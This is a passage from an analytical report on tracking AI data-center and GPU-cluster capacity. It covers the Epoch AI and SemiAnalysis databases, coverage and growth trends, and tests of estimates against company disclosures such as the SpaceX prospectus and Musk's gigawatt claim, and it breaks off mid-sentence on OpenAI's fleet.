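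Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested that four-to-one ratio against chip specifications and a performance model. He found it reasonable for inference, where Nvidia's advantage is about three to five times, but not for training the largest models, where the advantage is eight to ten times. His analysis shows that the claim is technically plausible, but that isn't evidence that Liang made it.

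Nobody has publicly authenticated the transcript. The Low Down, which published excerpts, describes its source as a PDF "claiming to be the transcript". In a 25 July report carried by Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said it had not verified the posts about the transcript. It also cited people familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek had paused a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. This suggests that there was a leak, but it does not show that any number in the document is accurate. The 20,000 H100e figure and the allocation of Huawei chips are therefore unconfirmed.

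DeepSeek's next data center may be easier to check. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). The chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, as much as Huawei's Horinger site in November 2026, and use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. At the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's Building 6, they would need about 280 MW of IT power. Cooling equipment for that load should be visible in satellite images.

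## Databases of data centers and GPU clusters

Collecting estimates for single sites under consistent rules lets users compare sites and measure growth. Epoch AI publishes two free databases, GPU Clusters and AI Data Centers. SemiAnalysis sells another, the Datacenter Industry Model, which tracks 5,000 facilities according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, November 2026) presents an academic inventory of 9,946 data centers, with site-level evidence of AI use for only 181.

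| Collection | An entry is | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU Clusters | A group of AI chips on one campus at one point in time | Over 500 clusters | Free |
| AI Data Centers | Neighbouring buildings with AI chips and a common owner or operator | 99 sites on 30 November 2026 | Free |
| Datacenter Industry Model | A data center, with or without AI chips | 5,000 facilities | Paid |
| Inventory by Xie and colleagues | A data center or campus of any kind, with a judgment about AI use | 9,946 facilities | Public archive promised on publication |

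### What counts as an entry

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built the dataset that became GPU Clusters. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, was a poor guide to AI supercomputers. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, cloud companies have little reason to do so, and Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. The Top500 also ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips mostly work with numbers that have fewer bits. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Top500 scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

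To qualify for the new dataset, a cluster had to be on one continuous campus, contain chips suited to AI and have at least 1% of the peak performance of the largest cluster at the time. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, so the threshold was 2,000 H100e. Epoch AI has since set a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100e for clusters that opened after 2024.

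If an owner expands a cluster substantially, Epoch AI creates a new entry and links it to the old one. An entry's opening date is when at least 80% of the chips could run a job. Owners rarely announce this date, so Epoch AI usually uses the first date with confirmation, which is often a few months late.

Epoch AI has deprecated GPU Clusters and directs users to AI Data Centers, where each site has one entry and each expansion adds a step to its timeline. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites but accepts smaller ones outside the United States, and it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so in practice the database covers only the next two or three years of planned construction.

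SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that fast networks connect, because a developer can spread one training run across them.

### How the collections find and check entries

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the clusters and chip counts mentioned on each page. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They added clusters from the Top500 and other lists. An Epoch AI employee checked over 500 important entries a second time.

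The full collection had 825 entries. For their analysis, Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside their definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might span several campuses, 15 whose existence was doubtful and 113 that were still planned. This left 470, which is a better measure of how much is known than the headline figure of over 500 clusters.

AI Data Centers depends less on what owners choose to announce, because Epoch AI can check their statements against satellite images and permits. SemiAnalysis uses similar evidence, including property records, power use and freedom-of-information requests, and tracks construction with software that analyses satellite images. Pilz and colleagues note that commercial databases usually don't disclose their methods and sources.

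Compilers of these databases also use one another's data. Epoch AI already had Stargate Abilene in GPU Clusters when it started the newer database, and it learned of the Goodnight site in Texas from Aterio, a commercial data provider. Xie and colleagues used commercial directories to find data centers and cross-check them. Two databases may therefore list the same site even if it was discovered only once.

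### Deciding which data centers are for AI

Xie and colleagues began with data centers of every kind. They gathered 14,939 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and other sources, then merged records that described the same site. For 181 of the 451 candidates with some link to AI, the evidence was specific enough to show that the owner had installed AI hardware or designed the site for it.

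They don't treat the other 9,765 as ordinary data centers. An owner that never mentions AI may still have a hall full of GPUs, so they classify such sites as unresolved. To judge the unresolved sites, they trained a model on features such as power capacity, rack density, cooling and PUE, and converted its results into simple rules. They tested each rule on companies the model had not seen:

enrichment = share of known AI sites among those the rule selects ÷ share of known AI sites in the whole test set

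If 2% of the test sites were known AI sites and a rule selected a group in which 10% were, the enrichment would be 5. Enrichment measures how well a rule finds sites resembling known AI data centers, but not how many of the other selected sites contain AI chips. The known sites may also be unusual because their owners talk about them.

Each borderline site receives a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the share of 5,000 randomly altered runs in which the method classified it as AI. A 100 MW site with a weight of 0.4 therefore adds 40 MW to the total. Xie and colleagues warn that the weight is neither a fully calibrated probability nor the share of a site's electricity that goes to AI.

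Their total for 2024 is 13.8 GW, including 1.1 GW in Tennessee. The Tennessee figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's timelines. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e at the end of that year, which would need roughly 145 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2 had not opened. The rest would have to come from other sites, mixed-use data centers counted at full capacity, or capacity that opened later. The inventory is useful for finding sites to investigate, but its capacity figures for a single state or year need checking.

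Other researchers buy the classification. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of how AI's electricity demand affects power systems, uses a field in Aterio's data that labels data centers by their main use. The study counts a utility as affected if at least one AI data center operates in its territory, so one wrong label can put a utility in the wrong group.

### Which site reached 1 GW first

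In January 2026, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagreed about the largest sites. SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as the two largest and put the Columbus cluster above 1 GW. Epoch AI had Amazon's New Carlisle site, which SemiAnalysis ranked fourth, reaching 1 GW first.

Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. SemiAnalysis combined several Google campuses, included ordinary cloud computing, and attributed only about 500 MW of the Columbus cluster to AI. Epoch AI lists Google's Columbus and New Albany sites separately and counts only AI chips. It estimates that they had 140,000 and 210,000 H100e, respectively, that month, compared with 470,000 at New Carlisle. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing capacity to power, the chips there would have needed about 620 MW, more than SemiAnalysis's figure for AI at Columbus.

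The date New Carlisle reached 1 GW also depends on whether the measure is facility power or IT power. It had 910 MW of IT power from about late March 2026, which is 1.09 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Its IT power passed 1 GW only in October. Data Center Richness described Epoch AI's milestones as IT power, but Epoch AI was tracking facility power when it launched the database in November 2025. Epoch AI also gives the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached a threshold, so its dates tend to be early.

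For anyone interested in training runs, it is more useful to know which site first reached a million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 did so in June 2026, with less than 1 GW of IT power.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that a database includes:

coverage = capacity at tracked sites ÷ capacity operating worldwide

Epoch AI takes the world total from its chip sales estimates and allows three months for installation. At the end of March 2026, it tracked 5.2 million H100e of operating capacity and estimated that companies had sold 20.2 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025:

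5.2 million ÷ 20.2 million = 26%

Coverage of AI Data Centers has risen quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | Not stated | 26% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 a few days earlier | 46% (90% interval: 30–79%) |

Coverage tripled in about a year because Epoch AI added sites faster than the industry grew. The database's total would have tripled even if nobody had installed another chip, so its increase doesn't measure the industry's growth worldwide.

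A rough calculation supports the latest figure. If companies had sold about 36 million H100e by the end of September, as the growth in sales suggests, 46% of that would be about 16.6 million. The tracked sites had 15.7 GW of IT power, so they would average about 1,050 H100e per megawatt, which is between New Carlisle's 790 and Abilene's 1,240. The interval is wide because both the sites' capacity and the world total are uncertain.

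Coverage can't reach 100% under the present rules, because the world total includes chips in small data centers and in those that opened before 2024. These gaps matter less for the largest training runs.

The estimate for GPU Clusters, 10 to 20% in March 2025, came from several comparisons. Pilz and colleagues counted 1.2 million chips in operating clusters, about 9 to 13% of the 9.6 to 13.1 million that public reports suggested companies had produced. This comparison counts an old A100 the same as an H100, so it isn't strictly a share of computing capacity. The result varies enormously by chip and by owner:

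| Group | Share in GPU Clusters |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| Apple's H100s | 0% |

Pilz and colleagues also checked whether they had found the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs. They had possible matches for 12 of the runs. Three of those clusters were in the dataset only because someone had reported the training run, and three more matches were unconfirmed. For the other six runs, or 24% of the 25, the cluster was recorded independently and its link to the run was confirmed or presumed.

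### Growth of the largest sites

Epoch AI's two databases are the main public source for how fast the largest sites are growing:

| Period | What the trend follows | Computing capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | Clusters among the ten largest when they opened | 2.5-fold a year (doubles in 9 months) | 2.0-fold a year (doubles in about 12 months) |
| Since mid-2024 | The single largest data center | 3.3-fold a year (doubles in 7 months) | 2.3-fold a year (doubles in 10 months) |

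The earlier growth in computing capacity came about equally from more chips and faster chips:

1.6 × 1.6 = about 2.5-fold a year

The power trend in GPU Clusters provides little additional evidence. Owners reported power for only 15% of the clusters. For the others, Pilz and colleagues calculated power from the number and type of chips, with the same allowance for other equipment in every server. The calculated values agree closely with the reported ones where both exist, but an error in a chip count would affect both trends.

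Since 2024, computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues measured growth of 1.34-fold a year for the earlier period, so the two databases show similar gains in efficiency.

It is less clear that growth in computing capacity has accelerated. The 2.5-fold figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and includes government supercomputers, whose growth was slower. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at company clusters and used the fastest number format each could run, the capacity of the largest grew 3.0-fold a year. Epoch AI tested the newer trend by randomly varying the sites' capacities and dates within their likely errors 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which includes both 2.5 and 3.0.

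Extrapolating the trends has given mixed results. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected a leading cluster of about 500,000 H100e and 600 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 that month was 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW, and the gap in power is larger than these figures show because only the 600 MW includes cooling. Epoch AI's newer trend line, from June, has done better so far. It gives about 1.45 million H100e for 30 November 2026, when Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was 1,475,000. Three days earlier, however, the estimate was 1,112,000, about a quarter below the line. Records rise in large steps, so comparing the two on a single date is a weak test.

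### Weak points in the trends

Databases are more likely to include clusters that companies publicize. Companies have reasons to announce a record-size cluster but few reasons to list their others, and Google in particular says little about its TPUs. Pilz and colleagues named a Meta cluster with 24,576 GPUs as the world's largest in June 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e on 11 August, three weeks before its estimated date for Colossus 1 reaching 100,000. The Papillion chips may not have formed one cluster, but the case shows how much a database built from announcements can miss.

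Omissions like this can bias growth estimates in either direction. Colossus 1's 200,000 chips in March 2025 were an eightfold increase over the Meta cluster in nine months, but a 2.5-fold increase over Papillion in about seven. A missing site near the end of the period would make growth look too slow. Epoch AI thinks the newer trend is probably missing at least one record-holder since August 2024, possibly outside the United States.

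Only a few sites have held the record. Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to 10 observations. The nine in its published table come from five sites, and three of the nine are from New Carlisle. If the estimate for New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips were 15% too high, all three would be too high.

Upgraded clusters create the same problem in GPU Clusters. About 6% of the entries have a later phase, and each phase can appear separately among the ten largest. Pilz and colleagues dropped an old phase from their totals once its successor opened, which avoided counting the same chips twice. The growth rate can also be correct, since an expanded cluster is larger. But some of the 57 clusters behind the trend are phases of the same project, so the 90% interval of 2.4- to 2.7-fold is probably too narrow.

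Errors from recording opening dates late matter less. If every cluster appears in the data three months after it opened, the trend line shifts by three months but its slope stays the same. The slope would change only if owners had become quicker or slower to announce their clusters.

Neither growth trend includes planned sites, so they affect forecasts but not estimates of past growth. Users who download GPU Clusters have to remove planned sites themselves. Epoch AI's entries include a 1.5 GW project in Neom, Saudi Arabia, planned for 2031 and marked "Uncertain". Epoch AI also lists Meta's Louisiana site at about 5.1 million H100e, a very rough figure based on the site's stated power capacity. AI Data Centers projected 3.7 million for the same site at the start of 2028.

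Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about totals of planned sites. Uptime expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power, and concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. If the assumptions are right, that is probably too low, because sites that fall short of their plans still use some power. If those sites averaged half their planned power, the share would be about 38%.

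Chinese clusters are harder to check. In the public version of GPU Clusters, Epoch AI removes their names and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,900 chips is listed as 10,000 and one of 15,000 as 20,000. This is to protect its sources, since Chinese websites have removed information after foreign reports drew attention to them. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their search method for China. The exact values still exist privately, so the rounding needn't affect Pilz and colleagues' results, but outsiders can't properly repeat the analysis. This limits outside checks on China's share of the dataset, which rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and fell to 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the rise was real or a result of low coverage.

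Circularity is a subtler problem. When Epoch AI calculates what each site contains, it excludes ownership data based on its own site estimates. However, the world total used to calculate the coverage figure can also depend on those estimates.

Until March 2026, Epoch AI estimated Amazon's Trainium2 sales from the number of chips at two sites and an assumed share of the total at those sites. Dividing the chips at those sites by the estimated total would therefore give back the assumed share. Amazon's own count has since removed this problem. For most Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, the world total is estimated from company revenue, so a mistake about one site has little effect on the total.

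## How the estimates compare with later disclosures

Companies eventually publish some of the numbers that outsiders had to estimate, usually to sell shares or impress customers. These disclosures are a better test of the estimates than the cooling model's error figures, which come partly from sites that Epoch AI used to tune the model. But companies have made only a handful of these disclosures, and some are less reliable than the estimates.

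### What counts as confirmation

A single paragraph of SpaceX's *S-1/A* mixes solid figures, plans and advertising. This amended prospectus is dated 1 June 2026.

The solid figures are for clusters that were already running. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s on 130 MW, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 processors on 210 MW and 110,000 GB300 processors on 220 MW. A company has good reason to get such numbers right because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

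SpaceX expected its planned expansion of Colossus 2 to add at least 220,000 GB300 processors and over 400 MW "once fully operational". The prospectus warns that such expectations are not assurances of future performance.

SpaceX's own figures don't support the advertised claim that xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The two finished clusters at Colossus 2 total 430 MW, and the figure of about 1.0 GW that SpaceX reports covers both Memphis sites.

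Matching a company's forecast doesn't confirm an estimate either. SemiAnalysis claims to have predicted that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, exactly matching the company's guidance. That prediction can't be tested until CoreWeave reports its actual year-end figure. SemiAnalysis also claims to have spotted delays at Core Scientific's data centers before CoreWeave's third-quarter results, which would be a better test. However, it picked both examples itself while defending its record.

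The table compares estimates with specific figures from companies. A positive error means the estimate was too high. The last row tests a claim by Elon Musk in the same way.

| Quantity | Estimate | Company's figure | Source of the company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs sold outside China by October 2025 | Epoch AI, January 2026: 4.3 million | 4 million | Nvidia's chief executive, late 2025 | +8% |
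| Blackwell GPUs sold outside China by October 2025 | Epoch AI, January 2026: 2.54 million | 3 million | Nvidia's chief executive, late 2025 | −15% |
| Trainium2 chips delivered | Epoch AI, January 2026: 2.5 million | 1.4 million | Amazon, February 2026 | +79% |
| IT power of the first cluster at Colossus 1 | Epoch AI, 2026 profile: 139 MW | 148 MW | SpaceX, June 2026 (130 MW plus 14%) | −6% |
| IT power per building at Abilene | Epoch AI, 2026: 105 MW | 103 MW | Oracle, September 2026 | +2% |
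| Facility power of Colossus 2 in January 2026 | Elon Musk, January 2026: 1,000 MW | At most 686 MW | SpaceX, June 2026 (430 MW plus overhead) | At least +46% |

### Nvidia's GPUs

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. The Blackwell figure counts dies, and each GPU has two, so Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwell GPUs. An analyst who missed this would overestimate Blackwell's total computing capacity by a factor of two.

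Epoch AI published its model after Huang's statement and adjusted its Hopper prices in light of it, so the comparison doesn't test a prediction.

The Hopper totals are compatible. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the true number was between 3.5 and 4.5 million, which includes Epoch AI's estimate of 4.3 million. The revenue figures differ more. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, while Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion, or $29,300 per GPU. Epoch AI's revenue estimate is 26% higher and its price estimate 17% higher, so most of the difference cancels when revenue is divided by price to get the number of GPUs. Some of the extra revenue may come from servers, software or the cheaper L40 GPU, which Epoch AI's model doesn't count separately.

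Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap. The estimate of 2.54 million GPUs equals 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million. If he rounded to 6 million, the true number was at least 5.5 million dies, or 2.75 million GPUs, so the estimate is at least 8% too low.

Epoch AI suggests several explanations, and its own prices show how much each could contribute.

Revenue assigned to the wrong generation could explain less than half of the 460,000 missing Blackwell GPUs. The model has 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang's total, worth $7.7 billion at the 2025 price of about $25,600 each. That would buy about 200,000 Blackwells. Nvidia's comments on how sales split between the generations were also fairly specific, which limits how much revenue the model could have misassigned.

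The model's GPU prices may be too high. Its price ranges imply an average of about $39,000 per Blackwell GPU, but the average would have to be about $33,000 for the same revenue to cover 3 million GPUs. That is the bottom of the range for GPUs in GB200 systems, so such an overestimate is possible but would be a large error.

The model prices every Blackwell GPU as part of a GB200 or GB300 system. Standalone B200s and B300s are slightly cheaper, and the less powerful B100 is cheaper still. If Nvidia sold many of these, the true number of GPUs would be higher than estimated, but the average computing capacity per GPU would be lower.

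The model's combined total of 6.84 million GPUs is close to Nvidia's 7 million, but it includes too many of the slower chips and too few of the faster ones. Comparing the totals in H100e is more useful for forecasting training runs. If every Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, the model gives 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's figures give 11.6 million, a gap of 7%.

### Other chip counts

Epoch AI's large error for Trainium2 came from the two-site method that it has since dropped. Forecasts of purchases tend to be too high because they rely on buyers' plans. In late 2024, analysts expected xAI to have 200,000 to 400,000 Blackwell GPUs by the end of 2025, and Musk had said that a cluster of 300,000 would be running in summer 2025. But the first 110,000 at Colossus 2 started up around October. Colossus 1 probably had another 30,000, judging by the 76,000 H100e that Epoch AI counts there in addition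 to the site's 200,000 older chips. The total is then about 140,000, which is 30% below the low end of the forecast. If the second Colossus 2 cluster had also opened by December, the total would be 250,000, within the forecast range, but satellite images make that unlikely.

Forecasts for Nvidia as a whole were also too high. In late 2024, an estimate based on packaging capacity put Blackwell sales at about 5 million GPUs in 2025. By October, Nvidia had sold 3 million, including the first deliveries in 2024. To reach that estimate, it would have needed to sell at least 2 million more in the last two months of the year.

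### Colossus 2 and the gigawatt claim

On 17 January 2026, Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operating as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reproduces his post and Epoch AI's reply of 19 January. Epoch AI wrote that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI had found cooling for only about 350 MW and expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

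At 2,090 watts of IT power each, 550,000 GPUs need about 1,150 MW. Cooling for 350 MW would support about 167,000 GPUs.

The prospectus later confirmed that Musk's claim was wrong. On 1 June, the two clusters that SpaceX listed as finished still had only 430 MW of "compute power". Adding the equipment outside the GPU servers, and then the facility overhead, gives:

430 MW × 1.14 = 490 MW of IT power

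490 MW × 1.4 = 686 MW of facility power

Even if both clusters were running in January and Musk meant the whole facility, he overstated its power by 46%.

Probably only the first cluster was running, and it would need about 335 MW of facility power, a third of what he claimed. In an image from 13 January, Epoch AI saw a large array of condensers that looked almost complete, and two more under construction. In an image from 6 April, it found the first array operating, and it dates the second cluster to that image. The January estimate of 350 MW fits this timeline, because that capacity was enough to cool the first cluster but not both.

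The power supply evidence supports the same conclusion. Mississippi's list of the Southaven turbines gives an expected output of 505 MW at the end of January. SemiAnalysis puts the site's generating capacity that month at 0.4 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*.

The May forecast also seems to have been right. Epoch AI later estimated IT power at 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June, so at a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power passed 1 GW between those dates. SpaceX hasn't confirmed the June figure, which reflects the expansion that SpaceX still described as a plan two weeks earlier. Epoch AI judged from cooling equipment and turbines that the work was finished. Musk's 1.5 GW arrived about seven months late, since estimated facility power didn't exceed that level until 30 November.

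Musk has been more accurate about chips already in use. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that Epoch AI relied on Musk's earlier statement that 110,000 GB200 GPUs were operational at Colossus 2. The prospectus confirmed that number.

Musk's statement of 25 September 2026 that the site had 550,000 GPUs working is harder to judge. Epoch AI's estimate at the time was 1,112,000 H100e, or about 440,000 GPUs, 20% below Musk's figure. By 30 November the estimate had risen to 1,475,000 H100e, or about 583,000 GPUs. Either Musk counted GPUs that weren't yet running, or the database was two months behind. A delay is plausible because the latest satellite image in the August version of Epoch AI's profile was from 23 June, and an estimate for a fast-growing site can be too low if nobody has bought a new image.

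### SpaceX's construction times

SpaceX reports in the prospectus that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days, a figure analysts can check against satellite images. Epoch AI's estimate is close, at 131 days from the start of construction on 24 April 2024 to the stage with 100,000 H100s on 2 September.

Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 is much longer than SpaceX's. SpaceX reports 91 days for the first cluster, but Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the working cluster to 19 October, 233 days later. On 8 September, after 192 days, the gas turbines were still not fully connected. The 91 days must therefore exclude several months of work. This matters because SpaceX compares its speed with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The benchmark is also for new construction, while Colossus 2 started from an existing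 building.

A forecaster who took 91 days as the time from bare ground to a working cluster would expect a similar site to be ready almost five months too early. The 64 days that SpaceX gives for the second cluster are no better as a guide, because more than five months passed between the images that Epoch AI uses to date the two clusters.

### Power per building

The estimates of IT power are close to the companies' figures at Abilene and Colossus 1. The 6% gap at Colossus 1 suggests that its estimate doesn't come from the prospectus. The 239 MW estimate for the first cluster at Colossus 2 equals SpaceX's 210 MW plus 14%, so it can't serve as an independent test.

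These results test the conversion from chips to megawatts more than they test the cooling model, because Crusoe had published the number of GPUs per building at Abilene and Musk had publicised the number at Colossus 1. Disclosures so far offer no comparable test for the harder case of sites whose owners have published neither chip counts nor megawatts.

### Five sites and one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. On 30 November 2026, three of the five had more than 1 GW of facility power. Only two had more than 1 GW of IT power, but comparing that figure with the forecast would be unfair.

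The table converts IT power using Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses an estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW, on later estimates | Delay | IT power, 30 November 2026 | Facility power, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Between 9 February and 23 March | Under 2 months | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW |
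| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June | 1 to 4 months | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached | Over 8 months | 636 MW | 763 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached | At least 6 months | 676 MW | 811 MW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About 1 November | About 3 months | 824 MW | 1,176 MW |

All five sites were late, even assuming a PUE of 1.4, which would give Fairwater Atlanta 890 MW and Prometheus 946 MW. The later dates are mostly Epoch AI's own estimates, so the table mainly compares its forecasts with its later observations. Abilene is the exception, because Oracle confirmed that only six buildings, with about 882 MW of facility power, were complete in September.

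If early and late errors were equally likely, the chance that all five results would be late is about 3%. The five aren't fully independent, since a shortage of turbines or transformers can delay several sites at once, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as bad luck. Epoch AI gives the earliest expected date for each milestone, which explains part of the pattern.

Abilene shows how a company's optimism gets into a forecast. When Crusoe had just framed the eighth building, The Information reported that the full 1.2 GW was expected in mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of July. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, but the buildings still weren't online in June. The site needed seven buildings to pass 1 GW. Oracle's April post about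 the site's operating capacity led Epoch AI to move its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

The forecast for Prometheus also wrongly included some buildings. Epoch AI had assumed that five of Meta's older data centers there held 129,000 H100s and that the first tent building was for AI. In April 2026 an industry expert familiar with the project corrected both assumptions, and Epoch AI cut the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Before the correction, Epoch AI's map showed Prometheus drawing about 691 MW, as Jacobs reported. The revised timeline shows the site reaching that level of facility power only with the increase scheduled for 30 November 2026. Satellite images could not have revealed the mistake because it concerned what was inside the buildings.

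The same November 2025 forecast was more accurate on size. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate a year later was 5% higher. It also expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, and its later timeline still has that date. But the completion of Microsoft's Wisconsin site has slipped from September 2027 to May 2028, so the list of late sites may grow.

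### Delays across the industry

Other analysts also expect many data centers to open late. The research firm Sightline Climate reported in February 2026 that 140 projects with a combined 16 GW were due to open that year, and it expected 30 to 50% of them to be delayed (described in Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). That is roughly 5 to 8 GW if the late projects are of average size.

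Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a similar finding from SynMax, first reported by the Financial Times. SynMax's satellite data suggested that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny being behind schedule, and both they and SynMax have a commercial interest in their claims.

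SemiAnalysis agrees that delays and cancellations are happening but disputes that everything is late. It sells forecasts, including the CoreWeave prediction, which it based on its finding that other data centers were on time. All of these forecasts are for 2026, so analysts can't check them until the year is over.

Three of the five sites in Epoch AI's sample were about three months late or more, a higher share than Sightline Climate or SynMax expected for the industry. The sample is small, and the sites were among the most ambitious projects in the country.

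### Which way the errors run

Where the number of chips was public, estimates of IT power have been within about 6% of the company's figure, one too high and one too low. Estimates of chip sales based on Nvidia's revenue were within 15%, again with errors in both directions. The worst estimate by far, for Trainium2, depended on assumed shares that nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic could check. Mistakes about what a building contains, as at Prometheus, can also be large, and an outsider may never discover them.

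When forecast opening dates are wrong, they are mostly too early, because forecasters take them from permits and company plans, which seldom allow for late equipment. A project is much more likely to open a year late than a year early. Companies also tend to overstate the size of their own clusters, at least when they post round numbers on social media. Estimates of what is already running can be too low, because new capacity takes time to appear in images and filings.

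Errors in dates may matter more than errors in power for forecasts of AI progress. The median delay among the five sites was about three months, while Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power corresponds to about two and a half months of growth in training compute.

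## Which AI developer uses the capacity

Even an exact chip count for a site does not show whose models run there. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. To judge how large a model one developer could train, a forecaster has to add up that developer's share of many sites, most of which belong to other companies.

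### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. OpenAI's capacity therefore appears mainly under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's mainly under Amazon and Google. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers.

The user of a site can also change without any visible work there. In May 2026, Anthropic took over Colossus 1 and rented part of Colossus 2, for a total of $1.25 billion a month. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. According to Heffernan, either party can end that deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

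Capacity is also hard to assign when a developer's models are sold through another firm's cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude models on their platforms, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and books all the revenue. OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's computing, and before 2026 it booked only its 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its estimate for Anthropic includes this capacity (roughly 10% of the total) and its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%. It is better left out of forecasts of training runs, because the developer may be unable to move those chips to other work.

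### From sale to operation

Deployment lag is the time from when a chip is sold to when it starts running in a data center. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer. The manufacturer then has to build and ship the servers, and the data center operator has to install them. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of one quarter, but acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence.

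Sales are growing so fast that even a short lag between sale and operation means many sold chips are not yet running. The estimate of 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 assumes a lag of one quarter, and a lag of two quarters would lower it to 12 million.

Applying one typical lag between sale and operation to every chip can give a misleading estimate of operating capacity. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025. Lags also differ between buyers, which matters when sales are growing. For example, if companies have sold 18 million H100e, up from 6 million a year earlier, and two thirds of all chips wait a year for installation while the rest start up at once, then 10 million H100e would be in operation. That total includes the 6 million sold by a year ago and a third of the 12 million sold since. Assuming a one-year lag for every chip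 would give only 6 million.

### OpenAI's fleet, estimated from power

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its computing fleet: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI converted the last figure into chips, drawing each uncertain input at random many times:
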